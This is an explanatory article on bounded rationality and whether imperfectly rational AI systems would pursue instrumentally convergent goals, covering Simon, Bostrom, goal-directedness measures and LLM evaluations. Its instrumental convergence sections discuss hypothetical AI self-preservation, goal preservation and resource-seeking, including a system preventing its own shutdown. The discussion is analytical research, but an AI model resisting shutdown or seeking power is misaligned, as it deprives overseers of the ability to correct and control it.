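# Bounded rationality in AI systems and how much of it is needed for dangerous goal pursuit

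## Bounded rationality and the instrumental convergence thesis

Bounded rationality means choosing actions that serve one's goals with limited information, time, memory and computing power. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in 1957 to correct economic theories in which people always make the best possible choice. The idea matters to AI safety because one of the field's central worries rests on an argument about rational agents. According to this argument, almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays in operation, has resources and holds power, so a rational AI system would seek these things whatever its goal. Actual AI systems reason imperfectly, which raises the questions of whether the worry still applies to them and how well a system would have to reason before it did.

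### What perfect rationality would require

In this literature, an agent is a system whose behaviour makes sense in terms of goals and beliefs about how to reach them. It is instrumentally rational to the extent that it chooses actions that serve its goals, given its beliefs. This definition does not depend on whether the goals are good, so a machine that efficiently counts grains of sand is as rational as one that efficiently looks for cures.

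Expected utility makes the notion exact. Utility is a number for how much an outcome is worth to the agent. To get the expected utility of an option, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

expected utility = p₁ × u(x₁) + p₂ × u(x₂) + … + pₙ × u(xₙ)

A perfectly rational agent takes an option that maximizes this sum. In an example adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, a bet loses €10 or wins €20 with equal probability, and the alternative is €4 for certain. If each euro counts as one unit of utility, the bet comes to ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5, and the agent should bet. If the chance of losing rises to two-thirds, the sum drops to 0 and the €4 is the better choice. An agent for which losing €10 would be ruinous, with a utility of −30, should turn down the bet even at equal odds, because the sum is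 then −5. This agent reasons as well as the first but values the outcomes differently.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility, whether or not it calculates anything, if its preferences meet three conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two options, and its rankings must not form a cycle. No option may be infinitely better than another. And if the agent prefers one option to a second, it must still prefer the first when each is combined with the same third option in a lottery at the same odds.

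### Why no physical agent can do it in general

The calculation takes seconds with one bet and one alternative, but it quickly becomes impractical as decisions combine. The philosopher John Pollock imagined someone planning a single week, with about 300 decisions and only two options for each. That gives 2³⁰⁰ plans, or roughly 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* notes. The count leaves out contingency plans, such as calling a taxi if the car fails to start. Faster hardware hardly helps, because each additional decision doubles the number of plans. A computer a thousand times as fast could handle only about ten more decisions.

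Beliefs raise the same difficulty. Expected utility theory requires an agent to know everything that follows logically from what it already knows. Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, pointed out in 1967 that someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π ought, according to the theory, to compute the digit first, even if the computation costs more than the prize. Even keeping beliefs consistent is not feasible. A truth table for 140 logically independent beliefs has 2¹⁴⁰ rows, and in an example from the philosopher Christopher Cherniak, an extremely fast computer would need 20 billion years to work through them.

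Exact maximising is still possible in problems that are small or have a convenient structure. Companies do it when they compute stock levels under simplified assumptions about costs. But no physical system, whether a person or a computer, can do it for every problem.

### Simon's alternative

Simon met the problem in the 1930s, in a field study of playgrounds in Milwaukee. Two city agencies shared the budget and agreed on the programme's aims, yet they quarrelled continually over how to divide the money between maintenance and play supervision. Under textbook economics, they should have compared what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but they had no way of working that out. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, Simon (1978) recalled that each agency fell back on a goal it could judge: the public works department looked after a green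 space, and the school board looked after a place for children to play together.

In his 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon proposed a theory of choice to fit the information and computing capacity that organisms actually have. Its central procedure is one he later named satisficing. The agent sets a threshold for what is good enough (its "aspiration level"), looks at options one after another, and takes the first that meets the threshold.

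Simon's example is the sale of a house. To set the best asking price for each day, the seller would need nearly complete information about the probability of every offer on every later day. A satisficing seller decides that $15,000 is acceptable and sells to the first buyer who offers it. The seller lowers the price if no such buyer comes and raises it if good offers come easily. Chess players similarly look for a good move instead of the best one. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side in the middle of a game allow about 10²⁴ sequences, and found in two trial positions that searching for clearly winning lines cut the number to fewer than 100.

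Critics reply that choosing the threshold brings back the original problem. A buyer who accepts the first car on the lot has set it too low, and finding the right level may take as much calculation as finding the best car. Some economists concluded that a bounded agent is really a maximiser that also takes into account the resources it spends on searching. Simon rejected this because the agent would then have to estimate what further search would require and what it would gain, in a situation already too complex for it. A threshold that changes with experience needs no such estimate. It does not guarantee a result anywhere near the best, but that seems acceptable for a procedure that an agent can actually carry out.

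Simon's agents still pursue goals, which is what matters about them for the question about AI. A chess player who examines 100 lines out of 10²⁴ is very far from perfectly rational but is still trying to win. A spectator who knows only that the player is trying to win can predict a good deal about the game.

### The instrumental convergence thesis

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument about rational AI systems its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He distinguishes final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which it pursues as means. According to his instrumental convergence thesis, several instrumental values make an agent more likely to reach its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". Bostrom infers that these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The computer scientist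 Stephen Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008.

Survival is the simplest case. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Bostrom makes similar arguments for keeping one's present goals, improving one's reasoning, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Later writers group most of these under "power", meaning the ability to achieve many possible goals, and use "power-seeking" to mean acting to gain or keep it.

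Even a modest goal can give a maximiser a reason to keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count repeatedly, since each check slightly raises the probability that the goal has been reached and nothing else it could do is worth more. A satisficer with a threshold of, say, 99 per cent certainty would stop. This is only partly reassuring, because satisficing determines when the agent stops searching for a plan, and the first plan to clear the threshold might itself involve acquiring a lot of resources.

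Bostrom's abstract restricts the instrumental convergence thesis to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence". By intelligence Bostrom means roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", so the thesis applies only to sufficiently rational agents. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise instrumental values, but allows that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, so the thesis does not require perfect rationality. Most of the discussion, however, concerns a hypothetical system that reasons far better than any human, and Bostrom does not specify the minimum level of rationality at which the thesis applies.

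Later work has not closed the gap. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) introduces instrumental convergence as a way to predict the goals of an agent that is only minimally rational, but the paper's formal model assumes an agent that maximises expected utility, which Tarsney calls a substantive assumption. Every real system falls somewhere between these two levels of rationality.

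Imperfect reasoning particularly affects the step in Bostrom's argument from the claim that certain means are useful for many goals to the claim that many intelligent agents will pursue them. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates these two claims. For example, money would be useful even to a person who has never thought of earning any. Whether something is useful depends on the goal and the circumstances, but whether an agent pursues it also depends on whether the agent notices that it is useful, can work out how to get it, and acts on the result.

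### Noise, limited ability and short horizons

An agent can fall short of perfect rationality in different ways, which lead to different behaviour. In the earlier bet, with equal odds and one unit of utility per euro, betting is the better choice. A noisy agent knows this and usually bets, but sometimes takes the €4 by mistake. An agent of limited ability may not know the odds, or may never discover that it can bet. If the €10 stake is due today and any winnings arrive next month, an agent with a planning horizon of one week sees a certain loss and declines, because only consequences within a week influence its choice.

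Formal models of imperfect choice often treat every shortfall as noise, with better options more probable than worse ones. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, describe a case that such models miss. An agent in a maze heads for an orange star when it can easily reach either that or a blue one. In another maze, the route to the orange star is the same length but harder to find, and the agent settles for the blue star. Limited search can explain the switch, but random slips cannot, because the value of the two stars and the length of the best route have not changed.

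The researchers then simulated five agents that looked between 1 and 20 steps ahead. A noise model fitted to the agents' moves showed no significant difference between them, whereas a model of limited search recovered their search depths almost perfectly. The researchers had built the agents to search in exactly the way this second model assumes, so the test favoured it. On records of real human behaviour, including chess games, their approach did at least as well as the noise models.

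Limited search and a short horizon overlap, since consequences that an agent cannot foresee cannot influence it. But an agent can have one without the other, as in a variant of chess that Simon described, in which players receive a payment every ten moves according to the pieces they have left. A program that calculated those ten moves flawlessly but counted nothing beyond the next payment would ruin its position on the tenth move to win a pawn. A careful amateur who protects the king with the endgame in mind has a longer horizon but much less ability. Simon expected machines to be uneven in this way. On an intelligence test broken down into separate factors, he thought a computer would look like a genius where a human looked like a moron, and vice versa.

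Each shortfall affects Bostrom's survival argument differently, which a single score for rationality would hide. Suppose a system is working towards a goal a year away and its operators plan to switch it off next month. If the system is noisy but understands the situation, it has the same reason to prevent the shutdown as a perfect reasoner, but acts on it less reliably. If it knows too little, it may never recognize that being switched off would keep it from reaching its goal. If its horizon is one day, it has no reason to prevent the shutdown, however capable it is within that day.

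### Four views

Researchers disagree about how rational an AI system must be to pursue goals dangerously, and in what ways. Some think a little rationality is enough, because even an agent that only roughly matches means to ends will tend to seek things that help with most goals. Others think the danger depends on specific capacities for pursuing a goal over long periods, which a system may lack even if it does well at other things. A third group expects capable systems to fail by making errors in no consistent direction, more than by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Thorstad and other critics doubt that rationality alone leads to dangerous power-seeking, because an agent may find power useful but care too much about other things to take it at humanity's expense. Much of the disagreement depends on whether partly rational systems become more rational, and on how current models behave in tests.

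## Describing and measuring agents between perfect and random

Asking how rational a system must be before it becomes dangerous requires a way to describe degrees of rationality. Economists and computer scientists have several models of imperfect choice, each describing one way of falling short of perfect rationality. AI safety researchers have built on these models to measure goal-directedness, which means either how well a goal explains a system's behaviour or how much effort the system puts into reaching it. The same agent can be assessed very differently depending on which model or measure is used.

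### Random slips and the Boltzmann rule

In the simplest model, an agent picks at random on a fixed share of occasions and takes the best option on the rest. Computer scientists write this share as ε (epsilon). At ε = 0 the agent is perfect, and at ε = 1 it is random. For example, an agent with ε = 0.2 faces the earlier choice between a bet worth 5 units of utility on average and a guaranteed €4. It takes the bet deliberately 80 per cent of the time and at random in half of the remaining cases, so it bets 90 per cent of the time in total.

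This suits mechanical failures, such as a robot arm that sometimes jams. But most mistakes become rarer as their consequences get worse, and these don't. The agent would miss the bet just as often whether the alternative was worth nothing or cost €1,000.

The Boltzmann choice rule, which borrows its form from statistical physics, makes large mistakes less probable than small ones. Each option has a weight that grows exponentially with its value, and the probability of choosing it is its share of the total weight:

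probability of choosing a = exp(β × u(a)) / [exp(β × u(a)) + exp(β × u(b)) + …]

Here u is the expected utility of an option, the sum runs over all options, and β (beta) is the rationality parameter. At β = 0, the agent is equally likely to choose any option. As β grows, the agent gets closer to always choosing the best one. With β = 1, it takes the bet 73 per cent of the time when the alternative is €4, and 99.3 per cent when the alternative is nothing.

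A value of β means little unless the utility scale is also given. Measuring utility in cents instead of euros makes every utility 100 times as large, so β must be 100 times smaller to describe the same behaviour.

The Boltzmann rule is a common choice in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. One reason is that the rule is the most random of all the patterns of choice that achieve a given average utility, so using it assumes as little as possible about the agent beyond that average.

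The Boltzmann rule works badly when errors are consistent. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that their repeated mistakes distort inferences about their preferences. If someone misjudges the traffic and misses the same train every Monday, an observer using the Boltzmann rule would infer that they don't much want to catch it.

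Learning causes a similar problem. A viewer who will turn out to love thrillers may spend the first month on comedies and documentaries. The plain rule uses the true values of the options, which this viewer doesn't know yet. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) instead apply the rule to the agent's estimates of those values, and assume that the estimates approach the truth with experience. This separates not knowing what is best from not choosing it, which a single β would mix together.

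### Satisficing and bounded optimality

Simon's satisficing becomes a formal rule once we fix the order in which the agent considers its options. The agent takes the first option x for which u(x) ≥ A, where A is the threshold. Suppose it considers the certain €4 before the bet. With A = 3, it takes the €4 every time, although the bet is better. With A = 4.5, it rejects the €4 and takes the bet. With A = 6, it finds nothing acceptable and has to lower the threshold.

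A satisficer thus repeats its mistakes, and they depend on the order in which it finds options, which may have nothing to do with the goal. The rule describes an agent that stops looking early. It leaves out errors in judging the options, because the agent can always tell whether an option clears the threshold. It also leaves out how fast the agent thinks and how much it can remember.

In 1995 Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, complained that work on satisficing had described real decision-makers without giving designers a general standard to aim for. Their own standard applies to programs instead of individual actions. A perfectly rational chess player would make the best move in every position. A computer could find that move by searching every line to the end, but the search might take 10⁵⁰ times too long, and the computer would lose on time. Yet a machine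 with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must have the best expected result under tournament conditions. That program is bounded-optimal:

best program = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, E)

L is the set of programs that machine M can run, V is the expected performance of program l on M in the environments E, and "argmax" gives the program with the highest V.

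Whether a machine's choice is a mistake can depend on its time limit. Russell and Subramanian give a machine three procedures that take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and produce answers worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. If the machine knows it has eight seconds, it should run the slowest procedure. If the deadline is instead equally likely to fall at any moment within ten seconds, the slowest procedure finishes in time in only 30 per cent of cases, so its average value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The five-second procedure averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and no sequence of the three does better. An observer who ignored the deadline would think the machine was making a mistake each time it chose the five-second procedure over the slowest one.

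Bounded optimality captures limited ability better than the other models do, because it accounts for the time and memory that thinking requires. It is less helpful as a measure, because it only distinguishes the best program for a machine from all the others. Nobody knows the best chess program for an 8-megabyte computer, for example, so nobody can say how far a given program falls short of it. The formula also uses the designer's utility, so a program can be bounded-optimal for sorting mail without containing any representation of that goal.

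### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox et al., 2024) turns the Boltzmann rule into a measure of goal-directedness. It builds on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. The measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better we can predict the system's behavior by assuming it has a goal than by guessing at random.

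In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of squares, with cheese equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The calculation has four steps.

1. Set out what causes what. The position of the cheese influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether it gets the cheese. Treat the move as the decision and the cheese as the suspected goal, worth +1 if the mouse gets it and −1 if not.
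2. Work out how a mouse with this goal would behave at every level of competence. At each level, assume that it achieves a certain average utility and is otherwise as random as possible. For a single decision this gives the Boltzmann rule, with a different β for each level.
3. Find the β that best predicts the actual mouse. Here it is the natural logarithm of 2. The weights are then 2 for moving towards the cheese and ½ for moving away, and 2 / (2 + ½) = 0.8.
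4. Take the average logarithm of the probability that this model gives to the mouse's moves, which is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19.

The same calculation gives these scores for other mice:

| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0.69 |
| 95% | 1.47 | 0.49 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.19 |
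| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.19 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0.69 |

A mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19, little more than a quarter of the maximum, because its behaviour is still hard to predict. The scale of utility does not affect the score, since the procedure always looks for the best-fitting β. The mouse would still score 0.19 if the cheese were worth 2 instead of 1.

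In the bottom row of the table, a mouse that never reaches the cheese scores as high as one that always does. The cheese changes sides at random, so a mouse that ignored its position would find it half the time. To miss it every time, the mouse must respond to the cheese's position as reliably as the successful mouse does. In the calculation, β becomes negative, and a chooser that always takes the worst option is perfectly predictable. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to know how likely it is that a system's performance is an accident. Anyone who finds it unnatural can use a variant they also describe, which gives a negative score to every policy that does worse than random.

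MEG is best read as an amount of evidence. The maximum for one decision is the logarithm of the number of options, so a mouse that faced two choices in a row, each with two options, could score up to 1.39 without being any more rational. In one experiment, the team used a small grid world with a cliff along one edge, enlarged the goal area from one square to four, and computed an optimal policy for each size. The score for that goal fell as the area grew, even though every policy was optimal, because an agent could more easily reach a larger area by luck. In another experiment, they mixed random moves into a good policy. As they raised the probability of a random move, ε, from 0.1 to 0.9, the score dropped towards zero, as expected.

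One theorem in the paper is relevant to instrumental goals. If a decision can influence a distant outcome only through an intermediate state, the agent's score for the intermediate state is at least as high as its score for the distant outcome. An agent that works towards something next week must therefore also appear to work towards something tomorrow. An observer does not have to wait a week to find evidence of goal pursuit, but cannot tell from this evidence whether tomorrow's state is a means or the final goal.

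The score depends heavily on what researchers choose to measure. Any deterministic system gets the maximum score for the "goal" of performing its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it produces would be pointless. A system strongly directed at something nobody thought to include may score close to zero.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) measure the goal-directedness of a policy, or pattern of behaviour, without specifying a goal. Their measure is the probability of getting the policy by picking a random goal and then a near-optimal way of pursuing it, divided by the probability of getting it by picking at random from all possible policies. In toy worlds with ten states, policies with a high ratio tended to avoid staying in one state and to keep more states within reach, features that earlier theory links to power-seeking. The researchers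 also trained a classifier that could tell whether a version of the language model LLaMA-2-7B had learned from feedback on one word fragment per text or on all of them, but detecting this difference in training falls far short of detecting a goal.

### Effort relative to ability

A low MEG score can mean that a system isn't trying or that it isn't able. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate these explanations. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities for a given goal, and calculate it as follows:

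goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of the model's abilities − random performance)

Suppose a tower of two randomly chosen blocks is 15 cm tall on average. A model that measures accurately enough to build a 17 cm tower, but builds one of 16.5 cm, scores 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that measures less accurately and builds a 16 cm tower, the best it can manage, scores 1. The mouse's score depends on its eyesight in the same way. Reaching the cheese 80 per cent of the time gives an average utility of 0.6, against 0 for random movement. The mouse scores 0.6 for this if it sees perfectly and so could have achieved 1, but it scores 1 if it sees so badly that 80 per cent is the best it could do. The mouse that always runs from the cheese, which had the maximum MEG score, scores −1 here if its eyesight is perfect.

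The researchers tested language models in a text environment, where a model types commands to measure, lift and stack three to five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall. Each measurement has a random error of about 10 per cent, and a model can repeat it as often as it likes. There were four tasks:

- **Information gathering:** build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, which requires finding out which two are tallest.
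- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers that are as nearly equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** choose the two towers and also build them, while a fifth of the actions turn into random ones and unrelated passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- **Combined task:** do the same without being told the heights.

To estimate what each model could do, the team tested it on each component separately, including estimating the height of a single block, listing the possible arrangements and building a specified one. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which the model made only its usual errors on each component.

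They ran eight models in March and April 2025: Gemini 1.5 Flash, 1.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash from Google DeepMind; GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o from OpenAI; and Claude 3.5 Haiku and 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic. Most did not make full use of their abilities. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came closest, and the data do not rule out full goal-directedness for either. The models had the most trouble with gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, noted that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

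Scores differed from plain performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost flawless at building an arrangement when that was their only task, but no better than the other models at the full task of planning and executing, which lowered their scores. The models ranked roughly the same across the four tasks. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash that its answer didn't matter worsened its results. Telling it to "really go for it" improved them somewhat, but they still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

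Long conversations can degrade a model's performance, which might have explained the results. To check this, the team led the Gemini models through the components one after another in a single conversation, and the models generally did better than on the full task. It is harder to rule out that the models were pursuing a different goal. Developers often train models to keep their answers short, so a model that measures each block once may be favoring brevity over the goal in the prompt. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model with a low score could still be vigorously pursuing another one.

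Newer models have superseded all eight. The team also left out reasoning models because those models often made up the environment's replies. The scores therefore don't indicate how current systems behave, although the method could be applied to them.

### Actions and beliefs

An agent can also try hard and reason well but still fail because it has the wrong picture of its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for such errors inside GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They had it walk to a goal square on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with anything from no inner walls to a full maze. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The researchers generated ten grids for each of 30 combinations of size and wall density, and ran the model ten times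 on each grid.

The model's moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and more cluttered. In one analysis, 97 per cent of moves were optimal on the smallest grids, 79 per cent on the largest, and 67 per cent in full mazes. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model responded to the task and not to incidental features of the layout.

Another test examined whether the model would fetch a key only when it needed one. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its wasted moves were towards the key. The researchers suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. An observer who saw only the detour might think the model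 had worked out a use for the key.

The team reconstructed the model's representation of the grid by training small neural networks, called probes, to predict the contents of each square from the model's internal activations. The probes identified about 70 per cent of squares correctly. They placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions on average, but often missed walls. The researchers then calculated the best moves on the reconstructed grid. On average, 57.9 per cent of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. The figure ranged from 37.4 per cent in mazes to 88.4 per cent on grids with few walls.

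This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate internal map of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The percentage needs some caution, though, because with only four possible moves, some mistakes will fit a wrong map by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one (about 87 against 82.5 per cent), so the probes evidently missed some of the model's information about the grid. When the researchers edited the activations, the model's behaviour changed only if they edited all layers at once, which leaves the causal link between the map and the moves uncertain.

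The probes also gave some indication of how far ahead the model planned. After the model had reasoned about its move, a probe correctly predicted the next step in 66 per cent of cases. No probe predicted all five of the next steps in more than about 7 per cent of cases, though guessing would succeed only once in a thousand times.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

All of these measures depend on assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann show that one cannot get the assumptions from the behaviour itself. They split an agent into a goal R and a planner p, which stands for everything rational or irrational in the way the agent turns its goal into actions. An observer sees only the result, p(R). For the mouse that reaches the cheese 80 per cent of the time, two of the possible explanations are:

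- Goal: get the cheese. Planner: take the better option 80 per cent of the time.
- Goal: avoid the cheese. Planner: take the worse option 80 per cent of the time.

Any goal can explain any behaviour, because for every goal there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour. The same behaviour could also come from a perfectly rational agent whose goal is to do exactly what it does. More observation doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

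When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue that preferring the simplest explanation fails here. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a few extra symbols, so explaining the mouse's behavior as a failed attempt to avoid cheese is about as simple as explaining it as a successful attempt to get cheese. Empty explanations, such as a planner that ignores its goal, are also nearly as short as possible. A sensible explanation of human behavior, by contrast, has to specify hundreds of biases and the strength of each.

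This last step is open to challenge, because a sensible account may be long and still be the shortest way to generate something as complicated as human behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann offer only informal reasons to think otherwise. A similar argument would seem to show that simplicity cannot separate the laws of physics from the initial conditions of the universe, which few physicists would accept. The point about reversal is stronger, because the two versions differ so little in length that the choice of programming language could determine which is shorter.

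Inverse reinforcement learning can sometimes recover an agent's rewards from its behaviour. According to results collected in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can reveal its rewards up to a constant, and watching experts with different planning horizons can reveal both their rewards and how heavily they discount the future. But these results assume that the observer already knows how the agent chooses its actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the need to assume a particular model of behaviour as a core challenge for the field, and notes that human data differ observably from data generated under the standard assumptions.

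How much an observer can learn from an agent's behaviour depends on what the observer assumes about the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compare two assumptions about an agent that is still learning. If the observer knows only that the agent's average loss from not choosing the best option shrinks to zero, the agent's behaviour can reveal at most which option is best. If the agent follows the Boltzmann rule, the observer can also work out how much better that option is than the others, because the agent chooses worse options less often.

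Time preferences add another difficulty. Many people would take €100 today over €110 tomorrow, but would wait the extra day if both dates were a month away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the behaviour of agents who discount the future in such ways generally reveals too little to work out which policy would be best for them.

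Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about each other's goals and mistakes, so they must share assumptions beyond observation and simplicity. One such assumption, that agents usually do better than chance at getting what they want, would be enough to rule out the cheese-avoiding mouse. Evidence from inside a system may also help, as in the work with GPT-OSS-20B. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, however, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that neither behaviour nor internal mechanisms can provide an objective measure of goal-directedness.

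The ambiguity does little harm as long as circumstances stay the same, since both accounts of the mouse predict the same moves. But if the mouse becomes more rational, one account predicts that it will always reach the cheese, and the other that it will never go near it. New surroundings also make prediction harder, even if the mouse is no more rational than before. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides the agent, and derive limits on how precisely its past behaviour can predict what it will do in an unfamiliar environment.

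### Why one number is not enough

A thermostat that turns the heating on in a cold room and off in a warm one has the same structure as the mouse that always finds the cheese. It gets the maximum MEG score for a single choice between two options and a full score on Everitt and colleagues' measure, yet it plans nothing and can do only one thing. A language model that knows how to measure blocks properly but measures each one only once scores lower, even though it is far more capable than the thermostat.

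Partial rationality therefore has several dimensions. Besides noise, limited ability and short horizons, an agent can fall short because its beliefs are inaccurate or because it applies little of its ability to the goal. Two other measures each reflect more than one of these dimensions. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts, and the task time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. A claim that AI systems become dangerous above some level of rationality is incomplete unless it specifies which of these quantities has to be high.

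## The argument that no agent is wholly without rationality

An agent can be noisy, slow, short-sighted or badly informed, but several philosophers have argued that it cannot lack rationality altogether. We explain an agent's actions by its goals and beliefs, and this works only if the actions fit those goals and beliefs at least some of the time. If this is right, every AI agent is somewhat rational, however poorly it performs. A further premise is needed to conclude that every AI agent is a reason for concern.

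### Cherniak's argument by elimination

*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak, 1981) starts from the fact that people predict each other quite well. In one story, Sherlock Holmes wants to know where an opponent has hidden a photograph. Watson throws a smoke bomb into the room and shouts "fire", and Holmes watches the opponent run to rescue it. Holmes can predict this without knowing anything about the opponent's brain, just by assuming that the opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and will act accordingly. Cherniak asks how rational a creature has to be for such predictions to work, and goes through the possible answers.

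One view is that an agent can have beliefs without being rational at all. On the simplest theory of this kind, which resembles one that Bertrand Russell held, an agent believes whatever it would affirm. Suppose someone affirms that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that everyone below the dam, themselves included, will then drown. The theory does not require this person to put the beliefs together, or to leave the valley after doing so. An observer who knew all these beliefs, and also knew that the person wanted to live, could not predict whether they would flee or stay. Every action would be equally probable, and nothing the person did could show that the observer was wrong about their beliefs.

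The opposite answer, that an agent takes every action that suits its beliefs and desires, is too strict. A single lapse of memory would disqualify an agent. Even one that was never careless would fail, because no physical system can do all the reasoning required. Cherniak notes that this is true even of a system with the resources of a whole galaxy and all the time until the heat death of the universe. For example, many mathematicians have badly wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms. An ideally rational agent who believed the axioms and wanted the answer would have it. Nobody had it in 1981, yet nobody inferred that mathematicians did not really believe the axioms. Because people are never ideally rational, assuming that they are is no better for predicting what they do than assuming no rationality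 at all.

This leaves minimal rationality, in which an agent attempts some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that, according to its own beliefs, would tend to satisfy its desires. These beliefs can be false. Running for the photograph makes sense given the opponent's beliefs, even though there is no fire.

Minimal rationality requires some reasoning as well as some action, since an agent that never drew a useful conclusion from its beliefs could act on them only by luck. The person below the dam must at least sometimes combine beliefs to reach a conclusion. The reasoning must be useful as well as valid. An agent that only deduced things like "it is raining and it is raining" from "it is raining" would make no mistakes, but it would not qualify as having beliefs. The agent must also resolve some of its contradictions. If it could hold any number of them, then for every belief an observer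 relied on, it might also hold the opposite belief and act on that instead.

Cherniak distinguishes this standard from several others, listed here from the weakest to the strongest:

| Standard | What the agent infers from its beliefs | Who could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief as assent | Nothing in particular | Anything that can say yes or no |
| Minimal rationality | Some of the useful conclusions | People and other finite agents |
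| Pragmatic rationality | All the useful conclusions it can feasibly reach | A finite creature that is never careless or forgetful |
| Ideal rationality | All the useful conclusions | No finite creature |
| Deductive closure | Every valid conclusion, useful or not | No finite creature |

A finite creature that aimed for ideal rationality would be acting irrationally, because perfecting its choices would take up time it needed to stay alive.

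The minimal condition is too easy to meet as it stands. A mouse that runs left or right at random, with cheese on one side, has a 99.9 per cent chance of reaching the cheese at least once in ten trials. It therefore almost certainly takes some of the actions that suit a desire for cheese, and is just as likely to take some that suit a desire to avoid cheese. Cherniak points out that, given enough time, random behaviour would probably fit any set of beliefs and desires. He therefore adds a requirement of "negative rationality", meaning that the agent must also refrain from enough of the actions that do not suit its beliefs and desires. The random mouse fails this requirement because it runs away from the cheese as often as towards it.

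This argument by elimination leaves out a creature that reliably does the opposite of what suits its beliefs and desires, like a mouse that wants cheese but always runs from it. Such a mouse is as predictable as a perfectly rational one, which is why the two get the same MEG score. Cherniak could reply that we would take the mouse to dislike cheese. In any case, it would have to work out which option was worst, so it would reason well even though it chose badly. It is therefore not an example of an agent with no rationality of any kind.

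### Davidson and Dennett

Other philosophers have set the standard higher. In a passage Cherniak quotes from "Psychology as Philosophy", Donald Davidson holds that to attribute beliefs usefully, we have to find "a large degree of rationality and consistency" in a person's behaviour, beliefs and desires. His example is someone who seems to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a. He doubts that we could say clearly what would convince us that anyone had all three preferences at once, because a preference makes sense only "against a background of coherent attitudes".

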